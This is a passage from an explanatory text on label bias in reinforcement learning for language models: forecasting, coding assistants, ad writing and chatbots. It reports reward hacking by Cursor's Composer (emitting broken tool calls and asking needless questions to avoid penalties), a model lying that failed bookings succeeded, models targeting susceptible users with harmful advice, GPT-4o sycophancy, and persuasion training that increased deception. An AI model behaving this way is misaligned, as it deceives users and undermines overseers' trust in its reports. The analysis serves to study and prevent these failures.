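All the simulations so far assume that patrols don't affect crime itself. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) tested that assumption in a large American city that used PredPol. In November 2019 the city added two kinds of burglary to the crimes the software forecast, which changed the boxes on officers' maps. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes officers had been told to patrol with similar ones they never saw.

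Sending officers to a box reduced serious property and violent crime by about three crimes per 1,000 boxes. There was some evidence that it also increased recorded traffic incidents, which officers have more discretion to pursue. Racial disparities in arrests widened for serious violent crimes because arrests of White people fell, and for traffic incidents probably because arrests of Black people rose.

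The Los Angeles trial found no such increase in disparities, but it compared two ways of choosing boxes, while Jabri compared boxes with and without the extra patrols. Both results could be right if the extra patrols widen disparities however the boxes are chosen.

Jabri's results also imply that the direction of the loop depends on the type of crime. If a system were trained on traffic incidents, its data would include more of them wherever it sent officers, so it would send officers back. If it were trained on burglaries, the data would include fewer, so it would lower its forecast and move the patrols elsewhere, possibly away from the places where they were most effective. The record filter would make this second error worse by discarding most of the discovered incidents from an area where patrols had already reduced crime.

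Either loop requires officers to follow the predictions. The Markup obtained arrest records from 11 jurisdictions and found that arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not PredPol had forecast a crime there at the time. Only one agency supplied enough data on whether its officers had followed the predictions to examine the predictions' effects. For the other agencies, nobody outside the police can tell whether the patrols had no effect on arrests or never took place.

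## Outcomes that go missing when language models are trained

Lenders see repayment only for the people they approve, and officers on patrol discover crimes only where they go. A language model that forecasts public events mostly avoids this problem, because a court, for example, rules the same way whatever the model predicted. The problem is worse for a model that writes code for customers, because what it writes affects whether anyone records an outcome. Training can then push the model towards answers whose outcomes go unrecorded.

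### Training a forecaster on the news

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained an open language model, Qwen3-32B, to forecast events in the news. Their software collected English-language articles published up to a cut-off date and wrote yes-or-no questions about events expected to resolve afterwards. Qwen received only material from before the cut-off and gave a probability p that the event would happen. A separate language model, the resolver, then searched later news to determine whether the event had happened. All the events resolved after Qwen's original training data ended but before the forecasting training began, so Qwen shouldn't have been able to recall the answers.

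The reward was log(p) if the event happened and log(1 − p) if it didn't. If the event's real chance is q, the average reward is

q log(p) + (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is highest when p = q. An honest forecast therefore pays best.

Qwen was trained with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It made four forecasts for each question, and each forecast's credit was its reward minus the average reward of the four. Suppose the forecasts are 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and the event happens. The rewards are −0.69, −0.51, −0.36 and −0.22, averaging −0.45. Training then makes the reasoning behind the 70% and 80% forecasts more likely, and the reasoning behind the other two less likely.

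A single outcome can be used to score all four forecasts, even if they differ widely. A lender could do the same only if it learned whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Turtel and colleagues trained a language model on 5,120 questions and tested it on 293 others from Metaculus, a forecasting website where people write the questions. Training lowered its Brier score (the average of (p − Y)², where lower is better) from 0.247 to 0.179. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, so before this training the model did barely better than that. A model from the same family with about seven times as many parameters scored 0.211.

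### Questions that never get an outcome

A forecast can't prevent its own outcome from being observed, but the outcome can still be missing from the training data. Turtel and colleagues discarded every question that the resolver couldn't settle with high confidence. This does no harm if the discarded questions are like the rest. They may not be, because events that happen are usually reported in the news, while there may be no record that an event didn't happen.

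Suppose 30 of 100 events happen. The resolver confirms 90% of those, or 27, but can confirm only 60% of the 70 that didn't happen, or 42. The training data then contain 27 "yes" answers out of 69, or 39%. A model trained on these data will learn to assign such events a probability of 39%, when the true rate is 30%. The outcomes are missing not at random, even though the forecaster didn't affect which ones were confirmed.

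The team's own test set of 500 questions can't reveal this error, because those questions went through the same resolver. The Metaculus questions are a more useful test because they did not. On them, training cut the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 0.22 to 0.10, so any bias from discarded questions was too small to cancel the benefit of training. The gap on the team's own questions was smaller, at 0.06. This may be because they share the training data's bias, or because they are more similar to the training questions.

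Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) lost far more outcomes in *FutureWorld*. Their system generates about 2,000 questions a day from 72 websites, keeps 500 that cover a balanced mix of topics, and has language models search the web and forecast the answers. All the events are due the next day. At 20:30 that day the system looks up the results, calculates the rewards and updates the models.

Over five days, the system discarded an average of 35.65% of questions, about 178 of each day's 500, because it could not retrieve an answer at the scheduled time. Some websites were slow to publish, and some events had been postponed or cancelled. Discarding questions because a website was slow is probably harmless, but discarding them because an event was postponed may bias the data. If the question is whether a rocket will reach orbit on Friday and the launch slips to Monday, the right answer is "no".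 Discarding such questions makes successful launches look more common than they are.

Han and colleagues say that losing unresolved questions wastes computation and training signal, since some answers would have appeared a day or two later. They therefore wait an extra day for answers in their separate daily benchmark. Eight days of training still improved all three models they tried, but the scores cover only questions that resolved.

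A question's deadline can also affect which outcomes enter a dataset. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about whether Sudan will experience a civil war before 2036. If a developer collects only questions that have already resolved, this one can enter the dataset only with the answer "yes", because nobody can confirm a "no" until 2036.

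The distortion can be extreme. Suppose 100 questions ask whether an event will happen before 2036, and 30 of the events will happen, including five that already have. Only those five questions have resolved, so the developer gets five questions, all with the answer "yes", even though the answer to 70 of the original 100 will be "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, were trivial to answer because of when they had resolved.

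Their remedy is to keep a question only if every possible answer could have been checked by now. The news forecasting system and the next-day system both roughly meet this condition, because their questions have deadlines a few weeks away at most. The drawback is that neither system trains on slow events.

Other questions are missing because nobody thought to write them. Paleka and colleagues describe a company that shuts down early in 2025. In 2024, someone could reasonably have asked a forecaster about its revenue for the third quarter of 2025, and the correct answer would have been zero. A developer who writes questions from 2025 news is unlikely to include that question, because journalists had stopped covering the company. Questions written after the event can also be absurdly specific, such as whether police will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Turtel and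 colleagues reduced this problem by writing questions only from articles published before the cut-off.

People's interests also affect which outcomes end up in the training data. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search the web and forecast questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. They kept resolved questions with at least $5,000 traded and a market price between 10% and 90%, which left 2,113 for training. About 40% concerned politics and 34% cryptocurrency or finance.

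The price filter removes questions that bettors considered nearly settled, so the model gets little training in making forecasts near 0% or 100%. The questions that remain are hard. Without access to market prices, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 but slightly worse than answering 50% every time. The market prices scored 0.189.

Afifi and colleagues set each forecast date 7 to 90 days before "resolution". If "resolution" means the day the market settled rather than its deadline, a version of the Sudan problem could return. A forecast date 200 days before the deadline would then reveal that the market had settled early, which usually means the event happened.

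| Where a label can go missing | Turtel and colleagues | Han and colleagues | Afifi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question never enters the data | No relevant news before the cut-off | Not due the next day, or not among the 500 kept | Little money traded, or price near 0% or 100% |
| Outcome unclear or late | Discarded | Discarded | Only resolved markets used |
| Model gives no valid forecast | Not stated | Lowest possible reward | Fixed low reward |

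A missing forecast is the one gap that the model itself can cause. Afifi and colleagues gave a reward of 1 − (p − Y)² for a forecast, where p is the forecast probability and Y is the outcome (1 or 0), and 0.55 for failing to submit one. A forecast of 50% scores 0.75 whatever happens, so the model can always do better by submitting a forecast than by not submitting one. During training, the share of questions on which the model submitted a forecast rose from 79% to nearly 100%. Discarding the unfinished attempts instead would have weakened the model's incentive to finish on hard questions.

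Forecasts may also influence events once people act on them. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists this feedback as an open problem. For example, a widely read forecast that a bank will fail could cause it to fail.

### Training a coding assistant on live use

Cursor, an American company, makes a code editor with its own language models. One of them, Tab, suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how Cursor trained it on those responses. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

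0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so it pays to stay silent when p is below 25%.

When Tab, Cursor's code-suggestion model, shows nothing, nobody learns whether the programmer would have accepted its suggestion. Cursor wanted Tab to hold back some suggestions because bad ones are distracting. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

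Composer, Cursor's larger model, carries out whole tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in March 2026, describes a similar method for training it. Cursor releases a version of the model to users, turns their responses into rewards, updates the model, and tests it for serious declines. If the results are good, it releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

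In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, this training raised the persistence of the model's edits in users' code by 2.28%. It also reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and response time by 10.3%. The increase in persistence is hard to interpret alone, because a model can achieve it by attempting only safe edits. The drop in dissatisfied messages is some evidence that users were better off.

A Composer task can lose its label at several points:

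- **The user leaves.** Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, notes in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast, that people won't use a bad model and so won't give any feedback on it. Cursor therefore trains the model in simulation first.
- **The user sees only one answer.** In simulation, a model can try the same task 16 or 128 times. Live use returns one result, so GRPO can't compare several attempts at the same task.
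- **The user doesn't react.** Someone may read an answer and move on. An open-source imitation of Cursor's method, described in RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, records a rejection if the user doesn't accept a suggestion within ten seconds. This resembles the medical datasets that count untested patients as healthy.
- **The answer contains a broken command.** Composer acts by writing tool calls, which are instructions for other software to carry out. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the tool call was invalid.
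- **The answer contains no edit.** Part of the reward depends on the edits, and there is nothing to assess if Composer only asks a question.

Broken commands and answers without edits are different from the other gaps because Composer's own output causes them. Training increased both.

### Why training favoured broken tool calls

Jackson and colleagues report that Composer began to emit broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so never received the negative reward. Simple arithmetic can produce this result without any planning by the model, although they describe it as something the model "figured out".

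Cursor hasn't published its reward formula, so we assume that a successful attempt earns +1 and a failed one −1. If the chance of success on a task is s, the average reward for a valid attempt is s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1. A broken call is discarded, so it has no direct effect on training.

Leaving broken calls unpenalised indirectly makes them more likely, because the probabilities of all the model's possible answers must add up to 1. When training makes a failed answer less likely, every other answer becomes more likely, including broken calls and other valid attempts. Training penalises those valid attempts in turn if they fail, but it never penalises the broken calls.

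Suppose Composer attempts a hard kind of task 100 times, and 10 of the attempts contain a broken call. Of the 90 valid attempts, 27 (30%) succeed and 63 fail. Each success makes valid attempts more likely, each failure makes them less likely, and the 10 broken calls have no effect. Failures outnumber successes by 36, so broken calls become more likely overall. On an easier task with a 70% success rate, the numbers are reversed and broken calls become rarer.

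In general, let b be the probability of a broken call. If the model only has to choose between a broken call and a valid attempt, the average change in the log-odds of a broken call is proportional to

b(1 − b)(1 − 2s).

This is positive when s is below one half, so broken calls become more common when failure is more likely than success. If b is zero, nothing changes, because the model must produce a few broken calls by accident before training can favour them. The model must also distinguish hard tasks from easy ones, or it would break its calls on both at the same rate.

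| Chance of success | Average reward for trying | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +0.4 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 30% | −0.4 | 0 | −1 |

Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. In the simplified version, a broken call then earns −1, and a valid attempt is better whenever it has any chance of success.

The tipping point is one half when training uses no baseline. Many training methods subtract a baseline, a typical reward, from each result, and a discarded answer then has the same effect as one that earned exactly the typical reward. Suppose Composer succeeds on 80% of its recorded attempts, for an average reward of 0.6. A task with a 60% chance of success earns only 0.2, below the 0.6 average, so training would favour broken calls on that task even though the model usually succeeds at it.

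This could also get worse over time. As the hardest tasks drop out of the record, the average success rate for the rest goes up, and slightly easier tasks fall below it. If tasks' chances of success are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the average starts at 50%. It rises to 75% once the tasks below 50% drop out, and to 87.5% once those below 75% do. Cursor's account doesn't mention a baseline, so there is no evidence that this happened to Composer.

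GRPO offers some protection when the model makes several attempts at the same task. If the average comes only from the valid attempts, their credits and penalties cancel out, and in the two-option example broken calls gain nothing overall. Live training gets only one attempt per request, so it has no such average.

Other developers still discard invalid attempts. *VeriGraph* (2026), a data-analysis system, excludes an attempt from training if it never submits an answer or makes no successful tool call. The stated purpose is to keep the model from imitating its own malformed output. A penalty would also discourage such output, without letting the model avoid bad results by producing invalid attempts. In *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), a small research model often collapsed into malformed tool calls after about 40 training steps. Its developers then stopped each attempt at the first malformed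 call and treated it as a format violation.

A penalty can correct a mistake only if it is tied to that mistake. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* points out that one bad tool call among hundreds barely changes the reward for a whole session. Cursor therefore inserted a hint at the point of the error, such as a list of the available tools, and trained Composer 2.5 to act more as it would have with the hint.

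### Asking questions to avoid risky edits

Composer also began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues say the share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor hadn't intervened.

The incentive resembles the one for Tab. In the simplified reward, an edit with a 30% chance of success earns −0.4 on average, while a question earns 0. Silence was the right choice for Tab when a suggestion's chance of acceptance was low enough, because the programmer hadn't asked for anything and could keep typing. But a Composer user has asked for a change, so a needless question wastes their time.

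Some questions are worth that time. If a question raises the chance of a successful edit from 30% to 80%, the later edit earns an average reward of 0.6. A reward based on the whole conversation would favour that question over one that only delayed the work. A small penalty for each question would also help. With a penalty of 0.2, editing earns a higher average reward than asking an unhelpful question whenever the edit's chance of success, s, is above 40% (2s − 1 > −0.2).

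Cursor said an unspecified quirk in its reward function kept the incentive to avoid edits from ever reversing. It found the problem by tracking how often Composer edited code, and then changed the reward. The success rate of the remaining edits would have been a poor warning sign, because it should rise when a model avoids difficult edits.

A model can also make the opposite mistake. If it gets too little reward for asking, it will edit code when the user only wanted an answer. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a test for this, made up of questions the model should answer without editing anything.

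Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking, or earning reward without doing what the designers want, is harder in live training because real users notice when a model fails to help. That is true only if users' reactions affect the reward. Users who received a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but Cursor had discarded those examples, so their annoyance could not affect the reward.

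### Answers that run past the length limit

Cursor has published little data on either exploit. Better measurements exist for a related case, in which a model reasoning through a maths problem reaches its length limit before giving an answer. Such an attempt normally counts as wrong. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system, tried leaving these attempts out of training because penalising them could punish sound reasoning just for its length.

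The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that when the team removed cut-off answers before calculating how much credit each answer deserved, the share of answers cut off increased. Accuracy across all answers fell, while accuracy among finished answers kept rising. A developer who looked only at finished answers would have thought training was going well, just as a lender can overrate its scorecard by testing it only on accepted borrowers.

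*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) found a similar pattern in coding models. The more cut-off answers the researchers excluded, the faster answers grew towards the length limit. When they excluded all of them, results improved quickly at first and then declined. The best results came from excluding a cut-off answer only if it met further conditions, such as not repeating itself.

Excluding long answers is sometimes justified. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) describes training in stages with increasing length limits. A short limit cuts off many good answers, and penalising them adds a lot of noise. In the final stage, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), penalising cut-off answers worked better because the model learned to be concise. Cursor saw no benefit from excluding them in small trials and kept them when training Composer 2.

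### When the model controls its own record

Refusals based on a credit scorecard also leave gaps in the data, which is how the acceptance cycle starts. But fitting the scorecard only brings its predictions closer to the repayments on record. Fitting doesn't reward the refusal of applicants who might default, and the scorecard can't keep a default on an approved loan out of the database.

Composer could do something similar by responding to a request in a way that left no outcome. Reinforcement learning compared the results of doing this with the results of attempting the task, so the missing outcomes were concentrated among the tasks where failure was most likely. A lender's records can be missing not at random because of what a loan officer knew, whereas Composer's were missing not at random because of the training itself.

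*Beyond Optimism* (2024) studies a formal version of this situation, where an agent's actions can determine whether it sees its reward. In one example, the agent can press a button to see its rewards, but it is penalized while they are visible. The best strategy is to walk to the goal without pressing the button, because the reward there counts even if the agent never sees it. By contrast, Cursor's original rule gave no penalty for an unseen failure, although the user still had an unfinished task.

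Discarding an example is safer when the model had no influence over why its outcome is missing. During the training of *iCoder-27B* (2026), a coding model, the testing software sometimes failed before it had evaluated the model's answer. Counting those cases as wrong trained the model on errors it hadn't made, so the developers excluded them. If these failures are equally likely for good and bad answers, the remaining outcomes are still representative.

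Even a well-meant exclusion can remove too much data. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which many good answers reached the length limit. A setting that excluded cut-off answers silently discarded most of each batch, and the model stopped improving until its developers raised the limit. In the iCoder project, a cap on prompt length removed few training examples but most of the validation tasks from one hardware-design benchmark. Until the developers raised the cap, the reported score covered only the tasks with the shortest prompts.

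## Clicks, ratings and other stand-in rewards for language models

Cursor's rewards went wrong because Composer could avoid leaving an outcome to record. But a developer who records an outcome for every answer can still reward the wrong thing, just as a risk tool trained on arrests learns to predict arrests rather than offending. The usual proxy labels for language models are clicks and users' ratings. These carry an added danger because a language model writes the text that users click on or rate, whereas the risk tool only makes predictions. Training can therefore favour text that gets clicks but lacks whatever the clicks were meant to indicate.

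### Training an ad writer on clicks

Meta offers advertisers a tool that suggests variations on their ad text, and they can run up to five versions. The tool's first models learned by imitating a curated set of rewritten ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a newer model, AdLlama, on click-through rates (the share of views that lead to a click).

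Advertisers had already been testing several human-written texts for the same ad, keeping the image, title and target audience fixed. The team turned these tests into about 7 million pairs of texts and marked the one with the higher click rate in each pair as preferred. Comparing unrelated ads would have revealed little about the effect of wording, since people click on restaurant ads and property ads for different reasons.

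A click rate exists only for a text that has already run, while reinforcement learning needs a score for every new text the model writes. The team therefore trained a reward model, a second model that gives any ad text a score r. It treats the chance that text 1 gets the higher click rate as

1/(1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))),

so equal scores mean 50% and a lead of one point means 73%. On pairs held out from training, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time. Part of the shortfall is probably noise in the clicks. The team required at least 2,000 views per text. At a click rate of 3%, that gives about 60 clicks, and chance alone typically moves the count by about eight in either direction.

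AdLlama then wrote ads and learned from their scores. The quantity it was trained to maximise was

r − β × (drift from the original model) − α × (length of the ad),

where β and α set the size of the two penalties. The length penalty was there because the model otherwise tended to write ads that were too long. Even with both penalties, the score kept rising after the ads had started to become repetitive or irrelevant. The team chose an earlier version of the model by checking it against another reward model, trained on different data, and by asking people to compare a small number of ads.

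In the live test, which ran for ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an imitation model. AdLlama raised the click rate from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative increase of 6.7% (p = 0.03). The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 13% for that increase, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, but not more ads.

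This is strong evidence that training on clicks produces more clicks. Jiang and colleagues also call the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, which doesn't follow from an increase in clicks. They acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for purchases, and say they used clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. They report results for clicks, views and the number of ads, but not for purchases. If 2% of clicks previously led to a purchase, a fall to 1.87% would cancel the gain. A vaguer or more exaggerated ad could plausibly cause such a fall by attracting people who lose interest once they see the product.

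AdLlama learned from human-written ads in a single round of training, so its own ads never affected its reward. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, that does learn from its own text. The system writes several titles for each product, tests them on shoppers against the existing human-written title, and trains on those that win.

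Many titles win by chance. If five generated titles were all as good as the human-written one, at least one would still beat it in five tests out of six. An early model trained on 50,000 winning pairs beat the human-written titles only 42.1% of the time. Chen and colleagues then gave more weight to titles that won by a wide margin, and halved the weight of any title that didn't also win in an identical parallel test. The full system, which also used a more varied set of candidate titles, raised the click rate by 1.11% and revenue per thousand views by 1.02%. If advertisers pay by the click, though, revenue would rise with clicks whether or not shoppers bought anything.

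### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

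A new signal can have this effect even if it is often useful. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up a share w of the total reward, the frank answer earns 0.8 − 0.4w and the flattering one earns 0.6 + 0.3w. The frank answer earns more while w is below about 29%. Raising w above that makes training favour the flattering answer.

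OpenAI didn't publish its weights, or a version of the model trained without the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI says only that each change "may have played a part". Its claim that the ratings contributed is plausible, and OpenAI had the best view of the training, but it made this diagnosis after the event. There is separate evidence that users like being agreed with. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, and that users trusted the sycophantic models more.

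OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. Users seemed to like the new model in a small live test, but that test measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in both the training and the test. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the numbers were good. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy at that stage and has since said it would add one. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

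### Treating susceptible users differently

OpenAI's update made the model more agreeable in general. Ratings could also teach a model to behave badly with only a few people, which would be harder to notice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. It held conversations in 28 settings, grouped into therapy-like chats, travel bookings, advice on risky choices and political questions. Other language models played the users and rated the answers. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then repeated the process with the updated model.

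In the booking conversations, the software always returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. Composer's broken tool calls had kept failures out of the reward calculation. Here the calculation included every conversation, but users didn't know about the failure unless the model told them.

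The therapy-like chats tested whether the model would learn to target susceptible users. Most simulated users gave good ratings to sound advice, but a minority approved when the model encouraged a harmful habit. Each user's description included hints about their character, such as being easily convinced. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and gave the others appropriate advice. This still happened when the susceptible users weren't described as gullible.

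Even 2% of users can have this effect if the model can tell them apart from the rest. Suppose harmful advice earns +1 from a susceptible user and −1 from anyone else, and sound advice earns the reverse. A model that has to treat everyone alike does best with sound advice, which averages 0.98 − 0.02, or 0.96. A model that can tell the groups apart earns 1 by giving harmful advice to susceptible users and sound advice to everyone else. The average gain is small, but the reward from the other 98% doesn't fall, so training on this reward does nothing to discourage the behavior. This is label bias in the strict sense, because the rating is a good measure of sound advice for one group and a bad one for the other.

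The problem barely shows up in average scores. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in safety training improved some of those scores but did little to fix the problem, even when it made up 75% of the data.

Another remedy was to have a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm. In the booking conversations, however, the model being trained stopped lying but began to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini was worse at recognising this subtler behaviour as harmful.

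Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the effect wasn't limited to one small model. The main limitation is that Williams and colleagues designed the susceptible users to reward bad advice, so the experiment shows how such ratings affect training but not how common they are. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, and a model would need that kind of information to target particular users. However, OpenAI's account contains no evidence that GPT-4o singled anyone out.

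### Competing for sales, votes and attention

Advertisers and political campaigns have a motive to train models on whatever wins people over. El and Zou (2025) simulated this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, chose between them. The researchers then trained the model on the version the majority chose. In a second method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict the simulated people's comments.

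El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals on new items and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. These are the results for text feedback.

| Task and type of harm | Qwen's win rate | Qwen's harmful share, before and after | Llama's win rate | Llama's harmful share, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
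| Elections, disinformation | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections, populist rhetoric | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media, disinformation | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media, encouraging harm | 57.5% | 1.6% → 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

The win rate is the share of contests that the trained model won against its original version, so 50% means no improvement. Harm increased in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which contained much less disinformation after training.

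The abstract makes this pattern look starker by pairing a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, although those figures come from different training runs. The run with the 6.3-point gain in sales had a 5.7% rise in deception, and the run with the 14.0% rise had a gain of 5.9 points. The abstract's election figures also come from different runs, and even from different models. The percentage rises are also relative to low starting rates. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose by 39.6%, which on 1,024 test products means about 13 misleading pitches instead of nine. El and Zou averaged three runs of the GPT-4o check, but this doesn't show how much the results would vary if they retrained the models.

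The deception also can't explain most of the extra sales. GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of the trained Llama's pitches, so even if every flagged pitch had turned a loss into a win, they would account for less than half of the 5.9-point gain. A likelier explanation is that the simulated customers preferred vivid, specific writing, and that some of the added details were false. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description hadn't mentioned silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, a change unlikely to have won over many readers.

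The sales gain did carry over to real people. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), they said the trained Llama's pitch would make them more likely to buy, though they didn't spend any money.

A follow-up, *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), supports the main finding but weakens the idea that the trade-off is unavoidable. It found that rewarding models only for how much they changed people's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour. It attributed some of the fabrication to deception and some to hallucination, in which a model produces false details without any apparent aim. But combining guidance on which strategies to use, a better starting model and a reward that took alignment into account made the models both better behaved and more persuasive. If honest persuasion can work as well as dishonest persuasion, the problem is mostly that the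 reward doesn't distinguish between them.

### How the loops could form

In the urn model of policing, patrols determine which crimes enter the record. Deployed language models could form similar feedback loops in several ways, but there is much less evidence for these loops than for proxy rewards causing harm in a single round of training.

**Users who dislike the model may leave.** Suppose a chatbot flatters its 100 users, and the 60 who enjoy flattery rate it well while the other 40 rate it badly. Its approval rate is 60%. If half of the dissatisfied users stop using it, the rate rises to 60 out of 80, or 75%, even though the model hasn't changed. The developer then trains the next version on ratings from a group that likes flattery more than the original users did. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some people who noticed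 sycophancy stopped conversing with AI and used it only for practical tasks. These self-reports don't show how many people left or what happened to the ratings afterwards.

**Published forecasts may change events.** A model rewarded for accuracy could then get a higher reward by causing what it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if the published forecast is 10%, but a forecast of 95% would start a panic and raise the chance to 95%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Under the reward −(p − Y)², the first gets −0.09 on average and the second about −0.05, because the outcome is more certain, so the reward favours the forecast that starts the panic. This argument is still theoretical. The effect couldn't have occurred with the news forecaster trained by Turtel and colleagues, because the events had already happened by the time the model was trained.

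**A model's text may enter later records.** Jiang and colleagues suggest training future versions of AdLlama on the results of its own ads. If most advertisers used its suggestions, the click data would increasingly cover one style of writing, and a style that the model had stopped producing would get no new clicks to bring it back. Jiang and colleagues see exploration, here meaning trying unfamiliar kinds of text, as an advantage of such repeated training. Alibaba's system already has part of this loop, because it imitates the style of example ads, some of which come from past successes with shoppers. Chen and colleagues measured the effect on clicks and revenue, but these measurements don't show whether the titles are becoming more alike from one round to the next.

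The experiment by Williams and colleagues comes closest to measuring a full loop. Each round's model produced the conversations for the next round. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. But the simulated users couldn't leave or change their tastes, so the loop ran only through the model's answers.

### The European Union's rule on feedback loops

The EU's AI Act has a rule on such loops, but it doesn't apply yet. It covers high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into use. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, developers must prevent, or at least minimise, "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and address any remaining loops with suitable measures.

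The start date depends on the kind of system. The rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the amended Act sets a date of 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

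The rule's wording fits a credit scorecard that keeps retraining on the loans it approved, or a patrol forecasting model that learns from the patrols it directed. It is less clear whether the rule covers a lender that replaces its scorecard every few years. It would cover an ad-writing model trained on clicks, or a general chatbot trained on ratings, only if the model's use counted as high-risk. Because the rule targets feedback loops, it would not by itself stop a developer from training a high-risk system once on a poor proxy and leaving it unchanged.

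## Detecting label bias when the true outcome is unseen

Some of the earlier label checks relied on information from outside the training data, such as Monedo's randomly approved loans or the surveys used to estimate unrecorded offences in Harris County. Other checks cost less or use data that already exist. Each misses some kinds of fault, so passing one is weak evidence that the labels are sound.

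### Counting the cases without a label

The easiest check is to calculate the share of each kind of case that has a recorded outcome. In the earlier medical example, where doctors test 80% of men and 40% of women, this check would have shown that the labels might be biased before anyone trained a model.

The count needs a log of every case, including those dropped before training. For example, a count based only on Cursor's original training set would have missed Composer's broken tool calls.

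Suppose a coding assistant receives 1,000 requests for small fixes and 1,000 for large redesigns.

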